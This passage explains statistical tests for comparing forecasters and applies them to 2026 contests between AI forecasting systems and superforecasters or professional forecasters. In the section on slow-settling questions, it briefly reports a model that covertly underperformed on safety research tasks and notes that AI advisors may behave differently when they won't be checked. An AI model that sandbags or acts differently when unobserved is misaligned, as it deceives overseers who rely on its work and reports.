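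A simulation in the Metaculus Journal, published by a forecasting website, gave similarly discouraging results. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* tests a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, against others whose forecasts contain random errors. It spreads the true probabilities evenly between 0% and 100%, adds the errors to the log odds, compares the forecasters by logarithmic score, and repeats the comparison 1,000 times. The table compares its results with predictions for the same set-up from the normal approximation behind the sample-size formula.

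| | Noisiest forecaster | Forecaster half as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the perfect forecaster | 0.080 | About 0.02 |
| Beats the perfect forecaster over 50 questions, simulated | 8% | 24% |
| Beats the perfect forecaster over 50 questions, predicted | 9% | 24% |
| Questions for an 80% chance of a significant result, predicted | About 230 | About 800 |

The forecaster who is half as noisy misses the true probability by 6.5 percentage points on average, yet beats a rival who always gives the true probability in almost a quarter of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the simulated test detected the difference less than half the time.

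All these figures assume independent questions. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,764 questions provide about as much information as 630 independent ones. The twenty suppliers whose fate depends on a recession are the extreme case, with a correlation of 1.

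Overlapping periods have the same effect. Suppose an advisor forecasts every month whether something will happen in the next twelve months. Forecasts made a month apart share eleven of their twelve months, those made two months apart share ten, and so on. If the correlations fall in the same proportion, the variance of the average is twelve times as large as it would be with independent questions, so 120 monthly forecasts, made over ten years, provide only as much evidence as ten independent questions.

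### Showing that two forecasters are about equal

Two forecasters can differ in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference between them. C and D have the same Brier score on their 40 questions, so the Diebold–Mariano ratio is zero. But the standard error of the difference is 0.034, and a 90% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −0.056 to 0.056. The record is compatible with a gap more than twice B's lead over A.

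To show that two forecasters are about equal, an evaluator can use an equivalence test. Before looking at the scores, the evaluator states a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The evaluator then tests two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the first forecaster is worse by at least the margin, and that the second is. Rejecting both supports the conclusion that the true gap is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

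C and D fail this test at a margin of 0.02. Even if they are equally accurate in the long run, they would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a margin of 0.01, the test requires about 1,930 questions, slightly more than are needed to detect a gap of 0.01.

The margin should reflect what a gap in Brier score would cost. The Brier score is twice the area under the Murphy curve, so for a company facing possible losses of 100, a gap of 0.01 costs about 0.5 per question, averaged over all contract prices. Whether that is negligible depends on the number of contracts.

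The baseball forecasts show how an equivalence margin that is too wide can mislead. Over 25,165 games, Choe and Ramdas estimated the betting odds' lead over FiveThirtyEight at between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The odds are therefore better, but with a margin of 0.01 the two also count as equivalent. That margin is far too wide for baseball, where the odds beat a forecast of 50% for every game by only 0.007 to 0.011, so a margin of 0.012 would count even that forecast as equivalent to the odds.

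Two forecasters can also be equivalent on one score without being equally useful to every user. C and D would not be equally useful to a company whose contracts cost 10, however many more questions like the first 40 they answered.

### Who is better in which circumstances?

An average can hide that each forecaster is better on some questions. In 2006 the econometricians Giacomini and White proposed a test of conditional accuracy, which compares forecasters given the information available when they make their forecasts. The evaluator chooses one or more conditions, such as whether a question is about finance, and weights the difference between the forecasters' scores on each question by 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. If the forecasters are equally accurate in all circumstances, each weighted average should be close to zero. With a single condition that always holds, the test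 compares overall averages.

C and D's records fit together in only one way, and it shows what their tied averages conceal.

| C's forecast | D's forecast | Questions | Events | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% | 8 | 0 | C, by 0.141 |
| 62.5% | 100% | 8 | 8 | D, by 0.141 |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 24 | 12 | Equal |

On the first eight questions, C and D have the same expected Brier score only if each event's true probability is 18.75%, halfway between their forecasts. There would then be a 19% chance that none of the eight events happened. D's eight successes would be equally likely under the same assumption, so both runs would occur together about 3.6% of the time. This is moderate evidence that C is better when C says 0% and D is better when D says 100%, provided the evaluator chose those conditions in advance. An evaluator who searches through enough conditions will find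 some that favour either forecaster by chance.

The conditions must also be known at the time of the forecast. If a company judged its advisors only on the suppliers that later failed, an advisor who gave every supplier a 100% risk would look perfect.

Giacomini and White's null hypothesis requires the two forecasters to be equally accurate in all circumstances. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, cite work by Zhu and Timmermann showing that this is almost never true in realistic settings. Rejecting the hypothesis is therefore unsurprising, and it is more useful to learn which forecaster does better under which conditions. Choe and Ramdas add that the test is valid only if the forecasters use a fixed window of past data and certain assumptions hold about how quickly dependence fades over time.

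### Checking the record as it grows

The tests described so far require the evaluator to fix the number of questions in advance. A company that checks its advisors' scores every month and switches as soon as one is significantly ahead will switch without good reason more often than the test's nominal 5% rate. In simulations, Henzi and Ziegel compared equally accurate forecasters on 600 questions with an ordinary 5% test. When the evaluator also ran the test after 150, 300 and 450 questions and could stop at any of those points, the rate of false alarms rose to 12%. With more frequent testing, it reached 15%.

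Choe and Ramdas solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true average gap up to that point. The company can therefore check the interval after every question and stop whenever it likes.

Their simplest version rests on a fact about gambling. Ville's inequality guarantees that a gambler who starts with 1, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. Let *S* be the running total of the observed score differences minus their expected values. If every difference lies between −1 and 1, as it does for the Brier score, then for any positive λ the quantity

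exp(λ*S* − λ²*t*/2)

after *t* questions behaves like this gambler's capital. So there is at least a 97.5% chance that *S* stays below (ln 40)/λ + λ*t*/2 forever. A matching lower limit brings the total risk of error to 5%, and dividing by *t* turns the limits into an interval for the average gap.

A single λ gives an interval whose width never shrinks to zero, but averaging the gambler's capital over many values of λ fixes this. Choe and Ramdas's main method also replaces *t* with a measure of how much the differences have varied, which makes the interval much narrower when the differences are usually small. The method works even if the gap changes or the questions are dependent, but it needs a limit on the size of the differences, so it can't handle the logarithmic score directly. Choe and Ramdas describe a rescaled version that can.

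In the baseball data, the sequence showed the betting odds ahead on average from about the 10,000th game, roughly four seasons into the ten-year record.

Henzi and Ziegel use the gambling idea to measure evidence. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The chance of getting an e-value of 20 or more is therefore at most 5% if that hypothesis is true. Evaluators can multiply the e-values from successive questions, as a gambler reinvests winnings, and can stop at any time.

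Suppose the hypothesis is that A is at least as accurate as B on every question by the Brier score. The hypothesis holds on a given question if the event's probability is on A's side of the midpoint *m* between the two forecasts. An evaluator who suspects otherwise chooses a probability *b* on B's side, then multiplies the capital by *b*/*m* if the event happens and by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *m*) if it does not. In their weather study, Henzi and Ziegel set *b* three quarters of the way from A's forecast to B's.

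| Forecasts | *m* | *b* | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10%, B 50% | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| A 10%, B 0.01% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.50 | 1.03 |

After all 100 questions the capital is 2.8, far below 20. The evaluator can keep adding questions without starting again.

The weather study compared three statistical methods for turning the output of weather models into rain probabilities at Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich airports: a flexible general-purpose method, a more specialised model, and a simplified version of that model. For next-day forecasts, the evidence that the flexible method beat the simplified model was strong after 9% of the data at one airport and 27% at another, but only after 85% at Zurich.

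The two kinds of test sometimes gave different results. In Brussels, the specialised model's next-day Brier score was only 0.001 better than the simplified version's. The Diebold–Mariano test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.07), while the e-value was over 100. Henzi and Ziegel attribute this to their null hypothesis that the simplified version is at least as good on every day. Evidence against that hypothesis can accumulate even if the average advantage is tiny.

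Choe and Ramdas consider this hypothesis too easy to reject. They describe a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on all other days. With enough data, an evaluator will reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, and could mistake that for a reason to prefer the worse forecaster. When Choe and Ramdas tested averages on the same weather data, they could no longer establish that the flexible method was better than the simplified one in Frankfurt. In Brussels, they found evidence that it was ahead in 2012 and again from 2016, but not from late 2012 to late 2015.

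An evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any time needs more data to detect the same difference. For differences with a standard deviation of 0.15, even an approximate large-sample confidence sequence tuned to 1,764 questions is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary confidence interval at that sample size. The evaluator needs still more data when answers arrive late, because new bets must be placed before the results of earlier ones are known. For five-day forecasts in Brussels, the Diebold–Mariano test gave strong evidence for the specialised model over its simplified version (*p* = 0.0003), but the e-value was only 3.4.

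### Testing for dominance

A Murphy diagram shows whether one forecaster dominates another on a given record, but the curves may cross by chance. Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, test the hypothesis that one forecaster dominates in the long run. The evaluator adds up the differences in elementary score at each threshold and finds the threshold where the supposedly dominant forecaster does worst. The evaluator then randomly flips the sign of each question's differences, using the same flip at all thresholds, and searches for the worst threshold again. After many rounds of new flips, the evaluator rejects dominance if the flips rarely produced a result as bad as the real one.

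The test can't reject the hypothesis that B dominates A. B does worst relative to A just above a threshold of 0.01%, where B's users lose about 3 more than A's because B missed three events, counting each possible loss as 1. Random flips produce a total this large whenever the differences on all three events keep their sign, which happens one time in eight. The test does reject the hypothesis that A dominates B. A does worst at a threshold of 10%, where its users lose 5.6 more than B's, and random flips produce a total that large only about 1% of the time.

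The test needs few assumptions about how the data arise, but its validity for one-sided hypotheses like these depends on an inequality that Ehm and Krüger conjecture but do not prove. Their simulations suggest that the test works well in practice. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, developed a related test for forecasts of financial risk. It tests each threshold separately and then corrects for the number of tests.

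Henzi and Ziegel's e-values give a different result for B. If B is at least as good as A under every proper rule on a question where B forecasts 0.01% and A forecasts 10%, the event's probability can't be above 0.01%. Otherwise, some user with a threshold just above B's forecast would do better with A. An evaluator can therefore bet against B's own forecast instead of the midpoint. If the evaluator uses A's forecasts as the betting probabilities, each question multiplies the capital by the probability A gave to what happened divided by the probability B gave to it. The final capital is 126, easily enough to reject the claim that B dominates A. Sign flips miss this because they don't account for how improbable the three events would be if B were right.

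Henzi and Ziegel applied both approaches to warnings of heavy rain, using only days when the forecasts gave it a probability of at least 50%. They expected the specialised model to beat its simplified version easily, because only the full model accounts for how much the weather simulations disagree. For next-day forecasts, they found evidence of this in Brussels, where the e-value was 3,703 on 116 days, but none at the other three airports. Ten years of weather contain few days of heavy rain, and they had used half of the data to fit the models.

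### Comparing experts by likelihood ratio

The capital of 126 is the likelihood ratio, the same ratio that favoured A in the argument for the logarithmic score. Game theorists arrived at it by asking how a decision maker should rank two self-proclaimed experts. When an expert is tested alone, someone who knows nothing can pass, as with the procedures that guarantee calibration. Later work extended this result to every test that never fails a true expert. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, showed that a simple test can identify the informed expert when there are two to compare.

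Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, look for a test that gives each expert a rank between 0 and 1, with the two ranks adding up to 1. They require it to satisfy three axioms:

- **Anonymity.** Swapping the experts' names swaps their ranks.
- **Freedom from error.** An expert must not expect the test to favour the rival strongly. For example, take any set of outcome sequences on which the first expert ends up with a rank below 10%. The first expert must consider that set at most one ninth as probable as the second does.
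- **Reasonableness.** If the second expert considers some set of sequences more than nine times as probable as the first does, the second must believe that the test could end up ranking the first below 10% on that set.

Let *f* and *g* be the probabilities that the two experts gave to everything that has happened so far. Ranking the first expert at *f*/(*f* + *g*) satisfies all three axioms. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that any other test that satisfies them must eventually give the same ranks, except on sequences to which both experts assign zero probability. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test is not free from error in this sense, since it picks the expert with the higher likelihood, however small the lead. By contrast, an earlier test in Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *On comparison of experts* (2017) names a winner only if the likelihood ratio grows without limit, and is otherwise inconclusive.

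The 2019 test also works in finite time. For any precision, say 1%, there is a number *K* that doesn't depend on the experts or the events. Suppose one expert is right and the other's forecasts are off from the true probabilities by at least a percentage point on more than *K* questions. Then there is at least a 99% chance that the right expert's rank will settle above 99%.

This guarantee requires one of the forecasters to be right, but the test produces equally extreme ranks when both are wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give an example in which the chance of rain is 50% each day, but one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the likelihood ratio favours the first by about 135 to 1, so the first forecaster's rank is above 99%. They consider this correct because the test is meant only to compare the forecasters, and 60% is closer to the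 truth. But a user could easily mistake the rank for the probability that the forecaster is right.

If the chance of rain is 50% each day, a forecaster who always says 60% and one who always says 40% are equally wrong. Each rainy day multiplies the likelihood ratio between them by 1.5 and each dry day divides it by 1.5, so the ratio never settles. After 100 days, there is almost a 50% chance that it favours one or the other by more than 20 to 1.

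The rank is just as fragile for A and B. A's rank on their record is 99.2%, but if one of the three surprises had not happened, the likelihood ratio would have favoured B by about 9 to 1. A's lead on the logarithmic score comes from the same numbers, and by the Diebold–Mariano test it is well within the range of chance. Unlike the likelihood ratio, that test doesn't assume that either forecaster is right, and it accounts for the lead's dependence on a handful of events.

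## Are AI forecasters as accurate as the best human forecasters?

In July 2026, the best AI forecasters scored so close to a panel of superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, that a test of equal accuracy did not find a statistically significant difference. In a second contest, AI systems and professional human forecasters answer the same questions, and there was almost no gap between them in either 2026 season. People disagree about whether these results make AI as good as the best humans, and some of them sell one kind of forecast or the other.

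### Comparing people and machines on different questions

The superforecaster comparison comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of them work, runs the contest. Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where the current price or crowd forecast serves as a probability. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data on armed conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia.

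All the human forecasts date from 21 July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the contest's data, reports that 39 superforecasters took part that day and that the leaderboard uses their median forecast. The AI systems now at the top of the leaderboard answered later questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the Institute confirming that the two sets of questions do not overlap.

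ForecastBench tries to compare forecasts on different questions fairly, which MacKay thought impossible. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier penalty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that this reduces the penalty for a bad forecast on a hard question and the credit for a good forecast on an easy one.

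A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled. On these, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173. Cassi AI's best system has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on a different, later set of questions.

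For dataset questions, which have no market price, the Institute fits a model that splits each penalty into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. If the same older AI models average 0.15 on one forecaster's questions and 0.11 on another's, a score of 0.12 on the first set counts as better than 0.10 on the second. When the Institute simulated contests with a known true order, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with that order, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

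The adjustment works best if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on all kinds of question, but Dominus found that it varies. Forecasters in general do better relative to the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. The difference is 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, but it is only 0.013 among the strongest entries. Reweighting to allow for the humans' mix of questions moves their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, which is too little to matter.

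It is harder to check whether market prices in 2026 are as difficult to beat as they were in 2024. Beating the price by the same margin now takes more skill if traders use AI forecasts themselves, but less if more of the newer questions come from thinly traded markets.

### The July 2026 result

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives one-sided p-values for the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI entries on both kinds of question combined. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The superforecasters ranked first overall, but if Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as they are, chance would produce a human lead at least this large about 41% of the time. The evidence for parity is weaker for the other three entries,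 since a p-value of 0.14 is quite compatible with a real human advantage.

Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. On market questions alone, the system scored better than the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. The Institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas dataset questions call for data that language models are naturally good at looking up. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

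The Institute cautioned that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable every year, and that the results may shift as more questions settle. It also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The Institute did not report an equivalence test, which it would need to show that AI and the best human forecasters are about equally accurate.

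### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company Hatch writes for, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It is also building its own AI forecasting tools. In *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the Institute's announcement, Good Judgment objected to comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company's own forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Earlier experiments found that teams outperform individuals. The human entry on ForecastBench is a median of 39 forecasts, which cancels out many individual errors but lacks the benefits of discussion.

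The company also doubts that market questions test judgment. Two of the Institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both resemble dataset questions, because sports statistics and climate records provide most of what a forecaster needs.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It could answer the complaint about old forecasts, but no results appear to have come out by early December. Good Judgment expects such a round to go out of date too and would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AI systems can all update their forecasts.

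Good Judgment's last complaint is that AI forecasters can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system in that test only matched the market, and according to its written explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

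The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but this is weak evidence of better judgment. A 92% forecast would have received a Brier penalty of only 0.0064, while the superforecasters' forecast would have received an infinite logarithmic penalty if the Fed had left rates alone.

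Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) later compared the company's superforecasters with the market on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. It reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. The gap would be wider if the Republican had won. Both sides forecast the same races on the same day, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. But four races, in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, contributed 0.012 of the 0.015 gap. In all four, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. A single national swing could produce all of these results, so the races are far from independent.

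### Measuring everyone against the market price

Entrants see the market price from the day the Institute builds the question set, ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters also saw this price on all 90 of their market questions, and some referred to it when explaining their forecasts. Any entrant could submit this price as a forecast, so it makes sense to ask who improved on it.

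Dominus compared the market with each of 527 entries that had at least 50 settled market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. With so many tests, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%.

Two entries, Cassi's best system and the superforecasters, came close, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to use the uncorrected values because other people had already singled out both entries. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the contest's designers chose as a benchmark before anyone knew the outcomes. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out for scoring well on many of the same questions.

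The test compares the 442 with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price they were shown. Dominus nonetheless describes them as having lost to the price they were shown. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. Some of the 442 may therefore have improved on the price they saw. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 239 score no better than the newer price and 204 score no better than the older one.

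The July result seems to mean different things depending on whether Cassi's system is compared with the superforecasters or with the market. The system has caught up with the superforecasters. Both have modestly improved on the market forecast they were given, while most other entries have made it worse. These findings are compatible because the first is about the difference between two entries and the second is about what each added to the market forecast.

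The market comparison also shows how little data there is on what each entry added. Cassi's adjusted market score is 0.0047 better than the superforecasters', but the confidence intervals for the two scores imply a standard error of about 0.012 for this gap. Even a gap as large as the superforecasters' entire lead over the market would not be significant. The standard error is this large partly because the two answered different questions, so luck in the outcomes doesn't cancel out as it would if they had answered the same ones.

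### The Brier Index

ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. A and B, whose Brier scores are 0.090 and 0.065, would score 70.0 and 74.5. For market questions, the leaderboard first adds the average difficulty of all market questions to the adjusted score. Dominus used the same formula to calculate the score someone would get by copying a price. The table gives the figures for August 2026.

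| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The Institute's own test models, without seeing the price | 51.5 |
| The same models after seeing the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price that entrants saw | 70.9 |
| A copy of the newer price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The Institute's test models are much simpler than the best entries. They did little better than always forecasting 50% when they weren't given the price, and even when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it.

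A forecaster's index can change even when the forecasts don't. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6 because the newer questions in the pool were harder. The best AI score had barely moved, but it had gone from just below the score for copying the due-date price to more than four points above it. Someone who compared only the published figures would wrongly conclude that the humans had got worse and would miss the AI systems' improvement.

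The index is also not a strictly proper scoring rule. Its makers originally said it was, reasoning that a higher index always goes with a lower Brier score, but two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the mistake. On a single question, the square root of the squared error is the absolute error, so someone who believes an event is 70% likely gets a better expected score by saying 100%.

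The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows. With two independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the best forecast is still 100% on both. With ten questions it is about 72%, and with 500 it is about 70.04%. Taking the square root reduces bad scores proportionally more than good ones, so a forecaster can gain from extreme forecasts, which make the overall score more variable. Over hundreds of independent questions, the average score hardly varies, so there is almost nothing to gain.

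Kučinskas and colleagues corrected the post and replied that the mistake does not affect the ranking. They take the square root only after averaging the Brier scores, so the forecaster with the better average Brier score also has the better index. If they had taken the square root for each question before averaging, they would have ranked forecasters by absolute error.

Their reply is right about the order, but the index changes how large the gaps look. When the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the best AI score was 0.103, extending a straight line through past AI results gave March 2027 as the date AI would reach the human level. The same method applied to the index gave May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. The July result came early in that range.

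### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Hatch calls for a contest in which humans and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring rules. Metaculus has run something close to this since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. It chose the ten people on the human team, known as Pros, for their records on its site. Hatch objects that the Pros are not superforecasters, who go through Good Judgment's own selection and work in its teams.

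In the spring 2026 season, the Pros and the bots (automated AI forecasters) had 99 questions in common. The Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots could not see them. Metaculus formed a team of the ten best bots based on their results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky answers to the 99. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

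The contest uses a head-to-head score. On a yes/no question it is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. This is 100 times the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores, so a negative number means that the Pros did better. If the bots gave 50% to what happened and the Pros gave 60%, the score is −18.2.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26, about the difference between assigning the actual outcome a probability of 50% and assigning it 50.13%.

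| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Significant Pro lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap was only 0.26 points (two-sided p = 0.935), and two equally accurate teams would usually end up further apart. Together, the gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true lead of about six points for either team, but not with a Pro lead like those of early 2025. The improvement from spring to summer could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.784).

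These results also make one of Good Judgment's arguments out of date. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros had won every comparison by a large margin. In September, Metaculus published its analysis of the spring season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, far below the ten best. The team's forecast is a median, which weights every bot equally, so weak bots can outweigh strong ones. A user who picks an AI advisor at random should not expect it to match the Pros. In a ranking of individuals, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

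Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. In late August they held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) takes this as a sign that AI is close to top human performance, but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in these tournaments. Alexander (2026) went further in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, and cited both ForecastBench and the Cup. Results from ForecastBench and FutureEval are consistent with AI equalling top human performance, but neither has shown a significant overall AI lead over its human panel.

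### What near parity leaves open

On questions that settle within months, the best AI systems and the best human panels now probably have about the same average accuracy. One may still suit some users better, because the two could be tied as C and D are, with one better at recognising safe cases and the other at recognising dangerous ones.

Users who would act on a very low probability should be especially careful with the ForecastBench result. Half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where the Brier score is least informative for these users. The bots also do well on Metaculus, which is reassuring because it uses a logarithmic score. But the two contests have different people, bots and questions, so a good result in one can't make up for missing evidence in the other.

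Even if AI forecasters match the best humans on average, they may not match them on every subject. Hatch expects AI to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable, and considers geopolitics, policy and emerging technology the hard cases. Metaculus asks about these subjects, but it spreads its questions over more than a dozen categories. If random variation were as large as in the spring season, a result based on ten questions on one subject would be uncertain by more than ten points in either direction. That is enough to hide a gap almost as large as the one between the Pros and the team of all 274 bots.

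Questions that take a long time to settle are largely missing from both contests. Metaculus chooses questions that will settle within the season or soon after. ForecastBench can include slower ones, but they don't count until they settle. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, 33 were still missing from the comparison two years later.

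## Does accuracy on quickly settled questions carry over to slow ones?

Forecasting contests mostly score questions that settle within months, and on those the best AI systems and the best human panels are now about equally accurate. A company may also need advice on questions that settle much later, such as whether anyone will still buy a supplier's main product in 2040. It then has to infer that an advisor who scored better than another on settled questions is also better on those still open.

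Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example from July 2026. Two AI forecasting systems put the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. The forecasts are close, but all three could be wrong, and nobody can check them for 14 years.

### What the inference needs

Even if an advisor's lead on settled questions is too large to be luck, it may not carry over to slow ones. The skill behind the lead may not extend to longer periods or other subjects. The questions that settle early may differ from the rest. The maker may have replaced the model that produced the record, or the advisor may work differently when its answers won't be checked.

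How much a lead is worth depends on how closely accuracy on quick questions tracks accuracy on slow ones. Suppose that, across many advisors, the two kinds of accuracy follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. If a company picks two advisors at random, the chance that the one ahead on quick questions is also ahead on slow ones is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

If accuracy on quickly settled questions has a correlation of 0 with accuracy on slow ones, the advisor with the better record on quick questions has a 50% chance of being better on slow ones. The chance is 63% for a correlation of 0.4 and 80% for 0.8. Even with a correlation of 0.8 and a perfectly measured record, the company would choose the worse advisor one time in five.

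Training doesn't directly reward AI advisors for being careful about distant questions. Turtel and colleagues, for example, could reward their models only for forecasts whose outcomes the researchers already knew. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some research tasks without saying so. A company can hide which questions it will check by mixing them with ones it won't, but the date in a question about 2040 shows that nobody can check the answer until then.

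### Long-range forecasts by people

Few old forecasts allow a fair test of long-range skill. Open Philanthropy points out that many are too imprecise to score, and that the data needed to check the others may be unavailable or no longer reliable.

One exception is a set of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The table compares the Brier scores of experts on each subject with those of the other participants.

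| Subject and period | How often it happened | Always stating that rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

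Over 25 years, the nuclear experts scored twice as well as someone who knew the true base rate in advance. Both groups were well calibrated, so the experts' advantage came from resolution, which was 0.046 for them and 0.023 for the others over all periods. The border experts had no advantage over any period. Forecasts became less accurate with time on both subjects, but error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders.

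So within each subject, the comparison at five years correctly indicated the result at 25 years. This is the best evidence that a lead can last, but there isn't much of it. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, and the main significance test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases. There were four nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance.

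The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat.

| Period | Nuclear experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one had used them by 2022, so the experts have the better record. That record doesn't help us choose between the groups' forecasts for 2047 or 2097, because those are almost the same. A single event could also have reversed the record. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts' average Brier score over the first two periods would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others.

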